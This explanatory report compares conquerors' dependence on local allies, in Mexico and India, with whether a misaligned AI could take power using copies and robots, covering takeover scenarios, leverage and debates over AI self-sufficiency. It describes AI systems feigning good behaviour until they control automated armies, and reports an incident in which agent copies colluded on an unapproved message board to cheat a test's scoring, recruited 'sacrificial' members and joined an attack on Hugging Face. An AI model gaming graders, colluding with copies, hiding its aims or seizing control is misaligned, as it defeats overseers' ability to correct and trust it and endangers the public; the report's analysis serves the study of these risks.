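# Whether copyable AI would need the local allies on whom conquerors depended

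## Local allies in past conquests and the question about AI

Small foreign forces have several times conquered much larger societies, often with help from people or groups within them. This report calls these helpers allies or collaborators, without moral judgement. Hernán Cortés took the capital of the Aztec empire in 1521 with an army in which only one or two men in a hundred were Spanish. The East India Company, a British trading firm, conquered most of India with soldiers recruited there. In both cases the conquerors relied on people with their own aims, who could bargain, go home or change sides. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have treated such conquests as precedents for an AI system that tried to take power. The comparison may be flawed because an AI that can copy itself might have little use for local help.

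### The conquest of Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 450 men, in defiance of the governor of Cuba. The Mexica, the people at the centre of the Aztec empire, ruled from Tenochtitlan, an island city in a lake where Mexico City now stands. *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig, 2016) reports that Cortés marched inland in August with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 warriors from the coastal town of Cempoala and 200 porters, and that the Tlaxcalans attacked him when he reached their border on 2 September. Tlaxcala was an independent state that was losing a long war against the Mexica.

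Crossbows and guns broke up the Tlaxcalan formations, but the Spaniards were too few to exploit the gaps. After some three weeks, Cortés had lost over 45 men and had almost no food left. The two sides then made an alliance. Cortés told his king that the Tlaxcalans had submitted because they could not beat him. In the extract from his letter reproduced in Fitch (2004), their leaders explain that Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, had surrounded them and cut them off from salt and cotton. Hassig thinks that Tlaxcala offered the alliance and that the offer was shrewd. The Mexica and the Tlaxcalans fought with similar weapons, so neither could easily break the other's line. The Spaniards could break the Mexica line, and Tlaxcala had enough men to exploit the gaps. Hassig's version is more believable, since a commander with some 250 men and almost no food could hardly have forced a surrender. Cortés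 also had a motive to improve the story. Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, describes his letters as legal pleadings, which he wrote to make his actions look lawful.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 with his Spaniards and a few thousand Tlaxcalans, and within a week he took Moctezuma hostage. The following spring, while Cortés was on the coast defeating a force that the governor had sent to bring him back, the deputy he had left in charge massacred unarmed people at a festival, and the city revolted. Cortés returned in June 1520 with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcalan warriors and came under siege. He fled on the night of 30 June. By Hassig's count, the Mexica killed or captured over 860 Spaniards in the escape, fewer than 500 got away, and every cannon was lost.

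The survivors made for Tlaxcala. According to Cortés's account, reproduced in Fitch (2004), *Xicotencatl and Other Tlaxcalan Leaders Promise to Help Spaniards*, the people of the first town gave them food and rest but accepted only gold in payment. Tlaxcala's leaders then came to see Cortés, spoke of the sons and brothers they had lost in his service, promised to help him until death and offered their city as a place to recover. The expedition probably could not have survived if they had closed the border.

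Smallpox, which the governor's force had brought from Cuba, reached the Valley of Mexico in October. Within a year it killed roughly 40% of the population of central Mexico, including the new Mexica ruler. At the end of December Cortés and his allies marched back. A claimant to the throne of Texcoco, the empire's second city, helped them make it their base, and they spent the spring fighting around the lakes. In late May 1521 they began their assault on Tenochtitlan, attacking along the causeways and with thirteen small warships on the lake. The assault ended on 13 August, when the crew of one ship caught Cuauhtemoc, the last Mexica ruler, as he fled by canoe.

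### How large the allied army was

The number of Spanish soldiers is fairly well established. Cortés reviewed his men at Texcoco on 28 April 1521, and two counts survive, about 904 from Cortés and 1,028 from his soldier Bernal Díaz. Ríos Saloma (2021) compares them in *El alarde cortesiano* and estimates 950 to 1,050 men.

Historians have only estimates of the number of allies. Ríos Saloma reports that specialists put it at 50,000 to 90,000 in the first days of the siege and 150,000 by June and July. Navarrete Linares (2021) suggests in *El tamaño de la guerra de 1521* that there were about 100,000 attackers, plus 20,000 to 30,000 carriers and helpers, against 40,000 defenders, but warns that all such figures are uncertain. Hassig describes three armies at the start of the assault, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 allies, or 60,000 to 75,000 allies in total. Kokotajlo (2020),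 who does not claim to be a historian, gives 80,000 to 200,000 in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay about AI.

The estimates differ partly because writers have different dates in mind, and the army grew as the Mexica weakened. *Cortés Gains More Indian Allies* (Fitch 2004) includes Cortés's description of six lake towns that had stayed out of the war. After watching the Mexica lose day after day and suffering raids from his ally Chalco, they joined him in the middle of the siege with canoes and warriors. Estimates also differ in whether they include porters and labourers. The underlying reports come from men like Cortés, who could count his own soldiers but had to guess the size of contingents under other commanders or take their captains' word. This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with AI, because even on the lowest estimate the Spaniards made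 up only about 2% of the force, and Hassig puts them at no more than 1%.

Cortés did not simply command the other 98 or 99% either. Navarrete finds it impossible to believe that he gave real orders to the rulers of Tlaxcala, Texcoco or Chalco, who were richer and stronger than he was and whom he relied on for food. In Navarrete's account, Cortés would have preferred to attack Tenochtitlan directly, but the allies proposed or imposed the long campaigns that first stripped the Mexica of their tributary towns. Native soldiers from central Mexico and Oaxaca went on to invade Guatemala with the Spaniards in 1524, and Matthew found in *Memories of Conquest* that their descendants remembered it as a joint invasion.

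The allies' role can also be overstated, since each side of the coalition supplied something the other lacked. Hassig points out that even in the last weeks of the siege, inside their own city, Mexica armies were still beating the allied ones. The Spaniards dressed gunmen in native clothing and hid them among the allied troops to lure the Mexica into attacking and then break their ranks.

### The East India Company's Indian army

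Britain conquered India with the help of sepoys, Indian soldiers who served the East India Company or, later, the British Crown. They were auxiliaries, meaning local troops who fight alongside a conqueror's own soldiers, and the Company paid, drilled and armed them itself. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, around 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 opponents at Buxar in 1764. The next year the Company gained the right to tax Bengal, India's richest province, and by the mid-1850s it governed two thirds of the subcontinent. Cartwright, in *Sepoy*, puts its army in the mid-nineteenth century at about 45,000 British soldiers and over 230,000 sepoys, so roughly five in six soldiers were Indian. Sepoys were employees, whereas Tlaxcala was a state with its own army and could negotiate as one. But sepoys could also act together, as much of the Bengal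 army did when it mutinied in 1857.

### Misaligned AI and what a copy is

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human societies against people's will. No such takeover has happened, so people who want to know how one might unfold look to conquests by humans.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers produce those numbers through training, an expensive computation that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Once training is done, anyone who has the file can run more copies of the model by loading it onto more chips. Each copy needs chips and electricity but no new training, and it starts with the same skills as the original. The copies can work on different tasks at the same time, each with its own instructions.

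Human conquerors could not add troops by copying them. A soldier takes nearly two decades to grow up, and Cortés could add Spaniards only when ships brought them. Hassig notes that hurricanes made such arrivals unlikely between July and November. Copies might also be more reliable than allies. If an AI's goals come from its training, its copies start out with the same goals, which gives it less reason to fear desertion. However, even copies that start out identical could come to work against each other if they have different instructions and experiences.

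Copying an AI also multiplies only the work it can do through a computer. Digging, lifting and repairing require robots, and people or machines have to build those robots, along with the chips and power stations the copies run on. Much of the disagreement about whether AI would need human help is about how much of this physical work it could take over, and how soon.

### Leverage

Leverage is what an ally can extract by threatening to withhold help. It depends on how much worse the conqueror would do without that ally. An ally has leverage only if it is needed, is hard to replace, can withhold help, and knows all this. The war in Mexico has an example of each of these four conditions.

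The Spaniards most plainly needed their allies in July 1520, when they had no cannon and paid gold for their meals. Cortés had seen the value of being able to replace one ally with another the year before, when Moctezuma's envoys were courting him in Tlaxcala and the Tlaxcalans were warning him against them. *Cortés Thrilled to Learn of Divisions and Conflicts in Mexico* (Fitch 2004) reproduces the passage in which he tells the king how pleased this made him. He thanked each party in private and let each believe that he trusted it more than the other. The allies' ability to withhold help came into question in 1521, when a Tlaxcalan commander, Xicotencatl, left the campaign and the Spaniards hanged him for desertion. Hassig thinks Xicotencatl was probably just going home for the farming season, and that the execution served as a warning to anyone else who was thinking of leaving.

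Local allies can use their leverage only if they know how much the conqueror needs them, and this condition is the easiest to overlook. Cortés's guns depended on powder that came by sea, and he knew the hurricane season would soon cut off the supply. Hassig believes that the allies did not know this and that Cortés kept it from them. Had they known that a pause in April would leave him short of powder until the following January, they could have asked for much more in return for continuing to fight.

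A made-up example gives the idea some numbers. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the conqueror, who wins with probability 60% with the ally's help and 10% without it. The ally's help raises the expected value of the war from 10 to 60, so the conqueror gains by paying any price below 50. In general,

$$\text{most the ally can extract} = V \times (p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}})$$

where $V$ is the value of the prize and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the chance of winning with the best alternative to this ally.

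If a rival ally appears with whom the conqueror would win 50% of the time, the most the original ally can extract falls to 10, even though it is as useful as before. If the conqueror would win 58% of the time with copies of itself, the figure falls to 2. An ally can therefore lose nearly all its leverage while its help is still worth having.

These figures leave out the cost of the alternatives, which are seldom free. If the rival demands 15 for its help, the conqueror's alternative falls in value from 50 to 35, and the original ally can ask for up to 25. If the chips, power and robots for the copies cost 10, the most the ally can ask for rises from 2 to 12. Copies remove leverage only to the extent that they are both cheap and good at the ally's job. If the two human allies agreed to withhold help jointly, and the conqueror had no copies to turn to, they could again extract up to 50 between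 them. All of these numbers are upper limits, and an ally that badly needs the conqueror's help, as Tlaxcala did against the Mexica, may settle for much less.

An ally also risks not being paid, because a conqueror that has won no longer needs its help. Unless the ally has some other leverage, it must rely mostly on the conqueror's good faith. Suppose the conqueror offers 80, payable on victory, and has a 60% chance of winning. The offer is worth 48 to an ally who is sure of being paid after a victory, but only 12 to one who sees a one-in-four chance that the conqueror will keep its word. The townspeople who insisted on gold in July 1520 avoided this risk. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies, although what those allies gained and lost varied a good deal.

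There are three views of how this would apply to a misaligned AI. The first is that copies and robots would replace allies by doing whatever work a takeover required, leaving people with almost nothing to withhold. The second is that AI will depend on people for decades, because the mines, factories and power stations that keep it running need human labour that machines will be slow to replace. The third is that AI would recruit human factions and win through them. Kokotajlo used Cortés as a precedent for this view.

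## The view that copies and robots would replace allies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument behind this view in 2022. He argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people, because they could outnumber people and control more resources, provided that they worked together. AI systems in that position would not face the shortage of men that Cortés did. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any person, which could invent decisive weapons or manipulate people at will.

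### How many copies the hardware could run

Karnofsky's estimate starts from the chips used to train a model. Training takes far more computation than running a single copy, so once training ends the same chips can run many copies. He assumed a model, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He adapted his computation figures from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Training would take about $10^{30}$ operations (an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), and each copy would need about $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run copies for a total of $10^{16}$ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to run for a year each. That is over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population.

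How many copies could run at the same time depends on how long the training took:

$$\text{copies at once} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{training time in seconds} \times \text{operations per second per copy}}$$

If training took a year, the developer's hardware could run about 300 million copies. If it took three months, the developer must have had four times as much hardware, enough to run nearly 1.3 billion. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and buy more chips, so the total might soon reach billions.

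The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that human-level AI takes a very large amount of computation to train. If a better method cut training to $10^{26}$ operations but didn't change the computation needed to run a copy, the training hardware could run only about 30,000 copies for a year. That figure is probably too low, since better methods tend to reduce the computation needed to run models as well, and a developer with such a product would buy more chips.

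Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a similar estimate for 2030 in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. They assumed that an AI would get as much done per operation as a human brain does. Estimates of the brain's computing power run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second, so their answer ranges from about 1 million to 10 billion copies. A caption in the web version gives 1 billion to 10 billion, but that holds only if a copy needs no more than $10^{14}$ operations per second.

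A copy can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, whereas the average American worker works about 1,800. Each copy could therefore do the work of almost five people, so the range becomes 5 million to 50 billion full-time workers, and Karnofsky's 300 million copies become about 1.5 billion. A developer could instead run fewer copies at a higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do a month of human thinking every day.

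These are all counts of workers at computers. For physical work, Forethought relies on a rough estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. It accepts that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task. The case for replacing allies is therefore weaker for physical work than for desk work.

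### Why rulers need other people

Numbers alone do not show that an AI could govern or fight without human help. The three Forethought researchers argue that even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, so they always keep some power. The researchers conclude that if AI systems could do all three jobs and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to win anyone over.

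In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military coup in Ghana. Discontent spread so widely afterward that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson thinks that with sufficiently powerful AI, such a government might replace the people who refused to cooperate, and strikes and civil disobedience would then lose their force. The ruler could also replace the supporters who had helped with the coup, which no earlier ruler could safely do.

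A coup may not need many robots either. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. A small force can therefore succeed if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won. Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated army might be enough, if the rest were built to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### From human plotters to an AI acting for itself

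The argument about coups concerns people who use AI to seize power. A post announcing the report, also called *AI-enabled coups*, adds that its scenarios "largely translate like-for-like" to AI takeover. Some of the steps do translate, since a robot that can do a soldier's job for a general can also do it for an AI. Loyalty may even be easier for an AI to secure. A human plotter has to get AI systems built to obey him and hide this from anyone who would object, whereas a misaligned AI's copies would start out with its goals.

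Authority is harder to transfer to an AI. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In the first, a head of state insists that the army's robots obey him personally. This depends on his existing command of the army, which an AI lacks. In the second, a developer builds a hidden loyalty into military systems. An AI that helped design those systems could likewise make them serve its own goals. The third is to hack the army's machines, which would work much the same way for an AI. The fourth is to build a private robot force in secret. A company director can sign for a factory and its materials, but an AI would have to deceive or recruit someone who could, or pass itself off as a customer.

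Singh's account of coups fits an AI less well than a human plotter. Soldiers who accept a new president expect to keep their jobs, pay and chain of command. They would have much less reason to accept an AI that openly took power for itself, even if it seemed to be winning. An AI facing a mostly human army would therefore need either a person to rule in its name or more force than a human plotter would need.

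After a takeover, a human dictator whose data centres failed could go back to governing through people, but an AI could not, because it runs on the data centres. Forethought's argument shows that AI could free a ruler from needing human soldiers and officials. An AI ruler could do without human help only if machines also did the work of keeping its hardware running.

### Threats against copies

Conquerors used fear to keep their allies, as when the Spaniards hanged Xicotencatl for leaving the campaign. An AI would have less need to frighten its copies, and its enemies might find them hard to frighten. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied AI takeover, made this point in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Developers start and end huge numbers of copies during training, and Shulman reasons that the goals that survive this process probably do not include a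 strong wish for any single copy to keep existing. A group of copies with a shared aim might then accept the loss of most of them, as long as a few survived to pursue it.

Human soldiers sometimes accept near-certain death too, but armies cannot count on it. An army of copies that reliably accepted it would be harder to deter or demoralise than any human force. In Shulman's most extreme case, even the threat of nuclear war would not deter the AI, because it could start such a war itself and rebuild afterwards.

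Shulman acknowledges that, to rebuild, the surviving copies would need machines that could make more machines, including chips, faster than the existing ones wore out. He calls this "a very extreme technological demand", since today's chip factories depend on enormous supply chains. Until an AI had such machines, a threat to destroy the power stations and factories would still be a threat to its goals, however little it cared about individual copies. Shulman also thinks that rival AI systems could deter one another, since a damaging war between two of them would benefit the others.

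### What a copy needs

Each copy uses existing chips, and a very large model needs many of them. In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman considers an 80-terabyte model. A single copy would need 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, although those chips could work on many tasks at once. Smaller versions of the model could keep many of its skills and fit on less hardware. Even so, Shulman expects an AI to be most vulnerable early on, when it depends on a limited number of large data centres that people can identify and attack.

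The chips also need electricity, cooling and repair, and the people who provide these could withhold them. How soon that would affect the AI depends on the job. If, hypothetically, a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, an AI with 300 million copies would still have about 220 million after three years. A walkout at the power stations could stop nearly all of them far sooner. Chip-makers would therefore have little leverage in a short conflict, while power workers could have a great deal, unless machines could do their jobs. Adding a billion copies would not reduce that leverage if none of them could repair a transformer. Estimates of how long AI would need such help range from years to decades.

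In Karnofsky's scenario, copies make human allies less important as the AI grows stronger, but it would still need them at the start. The AI systems would need somewhere to run where nobody could switch them off, and he suggested that they might use deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to get people to rent servers and property for them.

Shulman describes a way around this problem that may be the best case for the view. Competing countries build robot factories and automated armies because each fears falling behind. The AI systems that run them are misaligned, but they behave well until the machines are in place. One day the army ignores an order, and no human force can match it. By then the AI does not need to recruit anyone, because people have already built everything it needs. People still did an enormous amount of work for it, but they had no leverage because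 they did not know they were working for it. This scenario requires people to automate most of their industry and armed forces before they discover the misalignment.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether AI models can copy themselves, or self-replicate, and the results depend heavily on how much help the models get. In 2025 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it examined could produce a working copy of themselves without human help. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute used a harder set of tests, RepliBench, which covers the separate steps an AI would need to take to spread on its own. Leading models managed many of the steps, including renting computing power, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping new copies running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat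 of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

Models have become much more capable since then, so those results probably understate what they can do now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents could complete some tasks that would take people weeks. (An agent is an AI model that uses a computer to carry out a task over many steps.) When METR grades incidents in which agents overstepped their limits, it counts acquiring or using resources they were not meant to have as one form of overreach.

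A model that passed every such test would still be using other people's hardware. It could spread across more of the world's chips, which would make it harder to shut down. To manage without people, it would also have to make chips and keep the electricity on, and the tests do not cover whether it could.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

The best evidence so far of how large numbers of copies behave together comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, each in a closed-off computing environment meant to isolate it from the others. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved and used it to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

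Most of the agents appear to have been copies of one model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records with two METR researchers, and his *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that more than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of its first message. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent with a larger computing budget directed much of the research into cheating.

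This supports Karnofsky's assumption that AI systems could cooperate in large numbers without people to organise them. Cortés needed weeks of fighting and negotiation to gain his first major ally, while these agents were working together within hours. Some also behaved as Shulman predicted. Greenblatt reports that agents recruited others as "sacrificial" members, who deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for what they called the "collective". But ending a run early may have been a small sacrifice, because many agents thought they had already spoiled their chances on the test by seeing an answer they should not have seen.

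The copies did not all act alike. A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another agent, which had helped to start the attack, vetoed a plan to deceive people. An AI that relied on its copies might therefore face some refusals, as human conquerors did, although these refusals did not stop the attack.

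None of this was an attempt to take over. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. It is hard to say what they would have done with a more ambitious aim. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves, and its underlying motives were outside their remit.

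The agents depended completely on hardware that OpenAI's staff controlled. After the incident, the company deactivated the main model, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. OpenAI could have done this at any time, so it met most of the conditions of leverage. But it did not know what its agents were doing, and it kept supplying them with chips and power until it found out. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

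## The view that AI will need human workers for decades

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, thinks AI will probably need people to keep its hardware running for decades. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expects the dependence to end much sooner. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, their 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, they mostly agreed on what AI would have to be able to do but disagreed about how hard the physical part would be.

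### Self-sufficient AI

The debate was about "self-sufficient AI", which Cotra defined in January 2026 as a population of AI systems, together with the machines and buildings they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

Just keeping the existing copies running would take a lot of work. Chips fail and power lines come down, so the AI would need robots to repair and eventually replace them. To add copies, it could at first make its software more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would need more chips, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto the wafers in chip factories, and building more data centres and power stations. The robots would need factories of their own. In the long run, the AI would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran short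 and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run power stations through robots, but if people were still running them all when they died, it might not get its robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that the use of AI would lag behind its abilities for long. She expects the companies that make AI and its chips to automate their work within a couple of years of having the technology, since they are keen on new tools and face little regulation.

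An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But it might still take power before then. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people did key physical jobs for them.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones on the way to AI that doesn't need people. They concern how much an industry's output would fall if everyone in it stopped working. In every major industry so far, output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, would not bring in a crop by themselves.

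An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because dealing with them would reduce output by more than they added. Chess has already passed this point, since a computer playing alone wins more games for the same money than one working with a person.

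Suppose the industries that produce AI make 100 chips a year and would make 30 without AI. They reach adequacy when they could make one chip without people, parity when they could make more than 30, and supremacy when they could make more than 100. If ten chips wear out each year, making only one would shrink the stock, so adequacy is not enough for self-sufficiency. The machines would have to make more than ten.

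Cotra thinks AI is very close to adequacy in AI research and may already have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely manage it. She expects parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Physical production would follow, which would mostly require putting AI to work in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

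Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that AI will probably outdo the best human experts at all computer work in the early 2030s. Such AI could use human labour to build robots. She thinks the robots might be running and repairing the chip factories and gathering the raw materials within perhaps a year or two. So even Cotra expects a period of transitional dependence, when AI is powerful but still needs human labour to keep running. She and Lee disagree about how long that period would last.

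### The two forecasts

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and is more likely than not to arrive within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Both forecasts are judgements rather than calculations. Cotra bases hers on two expectations: that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI will become much more intelligent in general. Lee has watched robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare in most places. Lee suspects they needed too much repair and human help for a business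 with thin margins. He also points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work well but will still take years to replace most ordinary ones.

Cotra recalled in the debate that Lee would not be surprised if AI had the mental abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about robots, factories and mines.

### Robot hands and robot repairs

Lee doesn't think any humanoid robot on sale comes close to a person at handling objects. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Robots can dance, which is hard for people, but they struggle to pick up something fragile without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understood it, Brooks argues that nobody has the sensors to record what a hand feels, so developers lack the data to train robots on touch. Others reply that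 robots could make up for this with different sensors, as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lasers and radar.

Cotra suspected that software limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful. She was less sure about hands, and wanted to know whether someone with $100 million could build a great robotic hand today. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Lee conceded that poor hands might not matter much if the robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs.

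Lee puts more weight on wear and repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he thinks it is much harder to predict when robots will become durable and easy to repair.

Production is now growing fast, though counts for the first half of 2026 vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that two research firms put worldwide shipments at 19,100 and at more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. A third research firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). The highest figure, over 40,000 from China alone, comes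 from the head of another Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). The research firms' figures are probably more reliable, since industry bodies have a reason to count generously. Even so, IDC's total is more than five times its figure for a year earlier.

This growth counts against Lee by his own standard. He said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. He also said he would watch their cost and how easy they are to repair, which shipment figures don't measure. It is also unclear how much useful work the robots do. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report that says they have moved beyond small trials into routine use. But 廖's article, published a day later, says leading manufacturers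 are putting them to work on trial factory lines.

Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). If that figure doubled every year, a growth rate Cotra used as an example in the debate, factories would have built about 100 million robots by the end of 2036, though the number still working would depend on how long each robot lasted. Lee put the low end of the number needed to replace people at 100 million, and he thought it would take 10 to 20 years to reach that number after a working prototype existed.

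If each robot lasted five years, the number in working order would still be almost 100 million by the end of 2036. If each lasted one year, it would pass 100 million in 2037. But if each lasted only a week, as in one of Lee's examples, it wouldn't pass 100 million until 2043, when factories would be making over 6 billion robots a year. Lee is right that no realistic growth in production could make up for robots that break down every week. But they would need to last only a few years, not as long as a human body, and even less time if other robots could repair them cheaply.

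### Know-how in chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs running again. Much of what chip workers know is tacit knowledge, learned on the job and never written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Thousands of people in Taiwan have this knowledge, and an AI would have to acquire it.

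Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge while the workers were still there, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error, with the help of the textbooks.

In a government survey, companies said that engineers new to the semiconductor industry typically need one to two years of extra training, according to *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Those engineers can learn from experienced colleagues, but the people in Lee's example would have none, so restarting the industry could take much longer. An AI would have an advantage over both groups because once one copy had learned a job, the developer could copy that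 knowledge to the rest.

Lee also doubted that automating fabs would be very profitable. It would save wages, but he wasn't sure that fabs would make chips much faster without people. Cotra replied that the world needs more fabs, because demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply. Collier added that the United States lacks trained people to staff new ones. Karsten and Koslosky support her and also report that shortages of electricians and pipefitters have delayed major fab projects in Arizona and Ohio. According to InBusinessPHX's *McKinsey Study Puts New Numbers on U.S. Chip Workforce Challenge*, the US industry will need about 189,000 more workers between 2026 and 2030, including 104,000 engineers and 73,000 technicians. The shortage gives companies a strong reason to automate, as Cotra argues, but the estimate also implies that people will still do much of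 the work in 2030.

Lee guessed that fabs had already automated most routine jobs and still needed people to fix the machines. That description fits Samsung's fabs well, where machines do much of the core production work, such as moving wafers, while people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the building, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. Samsung has set up a robotics team to automate these remaining jobs. It plans to choose its partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and deploy robots from 2028. Routine equipment maintenance will probably come first, reports Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. Samsung is also reportedly working with two rivals, SK Hynix and Micron, on common charging standards for fab robots, according to Chen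 (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*.

The American chip-maker GlobalFoundries has two four-legged robots in Singapore that have made more than 90,000 inspections since April 2026, with a 99% success rate, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). In early 2027 the company will begin testing Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, partly to find out what a humanoid could usefully do in a chip factory.

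Chip-makers are trying to automate the work that Lee thinks will keep people necessary, but the effort is at an early stage. If Samsung keeps to its schedule, it will have about eight years to show that its robots work before Cotra's ten years are up. The robots would also have to do much more than routine maintenance, since a self-sufficient AI would need to handle faults nobody had seen before. Data centres also need repairs, which poses a similar problem on a smaller scale.

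### Scattered work and the last 1% of each job

Many jobs that support AI take place far from any fab or data centre. Lee said that if the chip industry needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. People also climb poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. These tasks are spread too widely for one small group of workers to cover.

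Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on most of this work at around the same time, as developers train them on a wider range of tasks. She thinks the change will resemble what happened in software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions over roughly the same period, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

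Lee's argument may also overstate how much work an AI would need done. A large part of today's economy exists to feed, house and entertain people. A self-sufficient AI could let most farms and hospitals close and stop repairing cables that served only homes. It would still need the mine in Chile if its chips, robots or power lines used what the mine produced.

Lee's most general argument is that companies will need people for the small part of each job that machines can't do. For most factory tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest, and expand production this way. The last 1% can matter a lot. If the 99% success rate of the inspection robots in Singapore applies to single inspections, about 900 of the 90,000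 failed.

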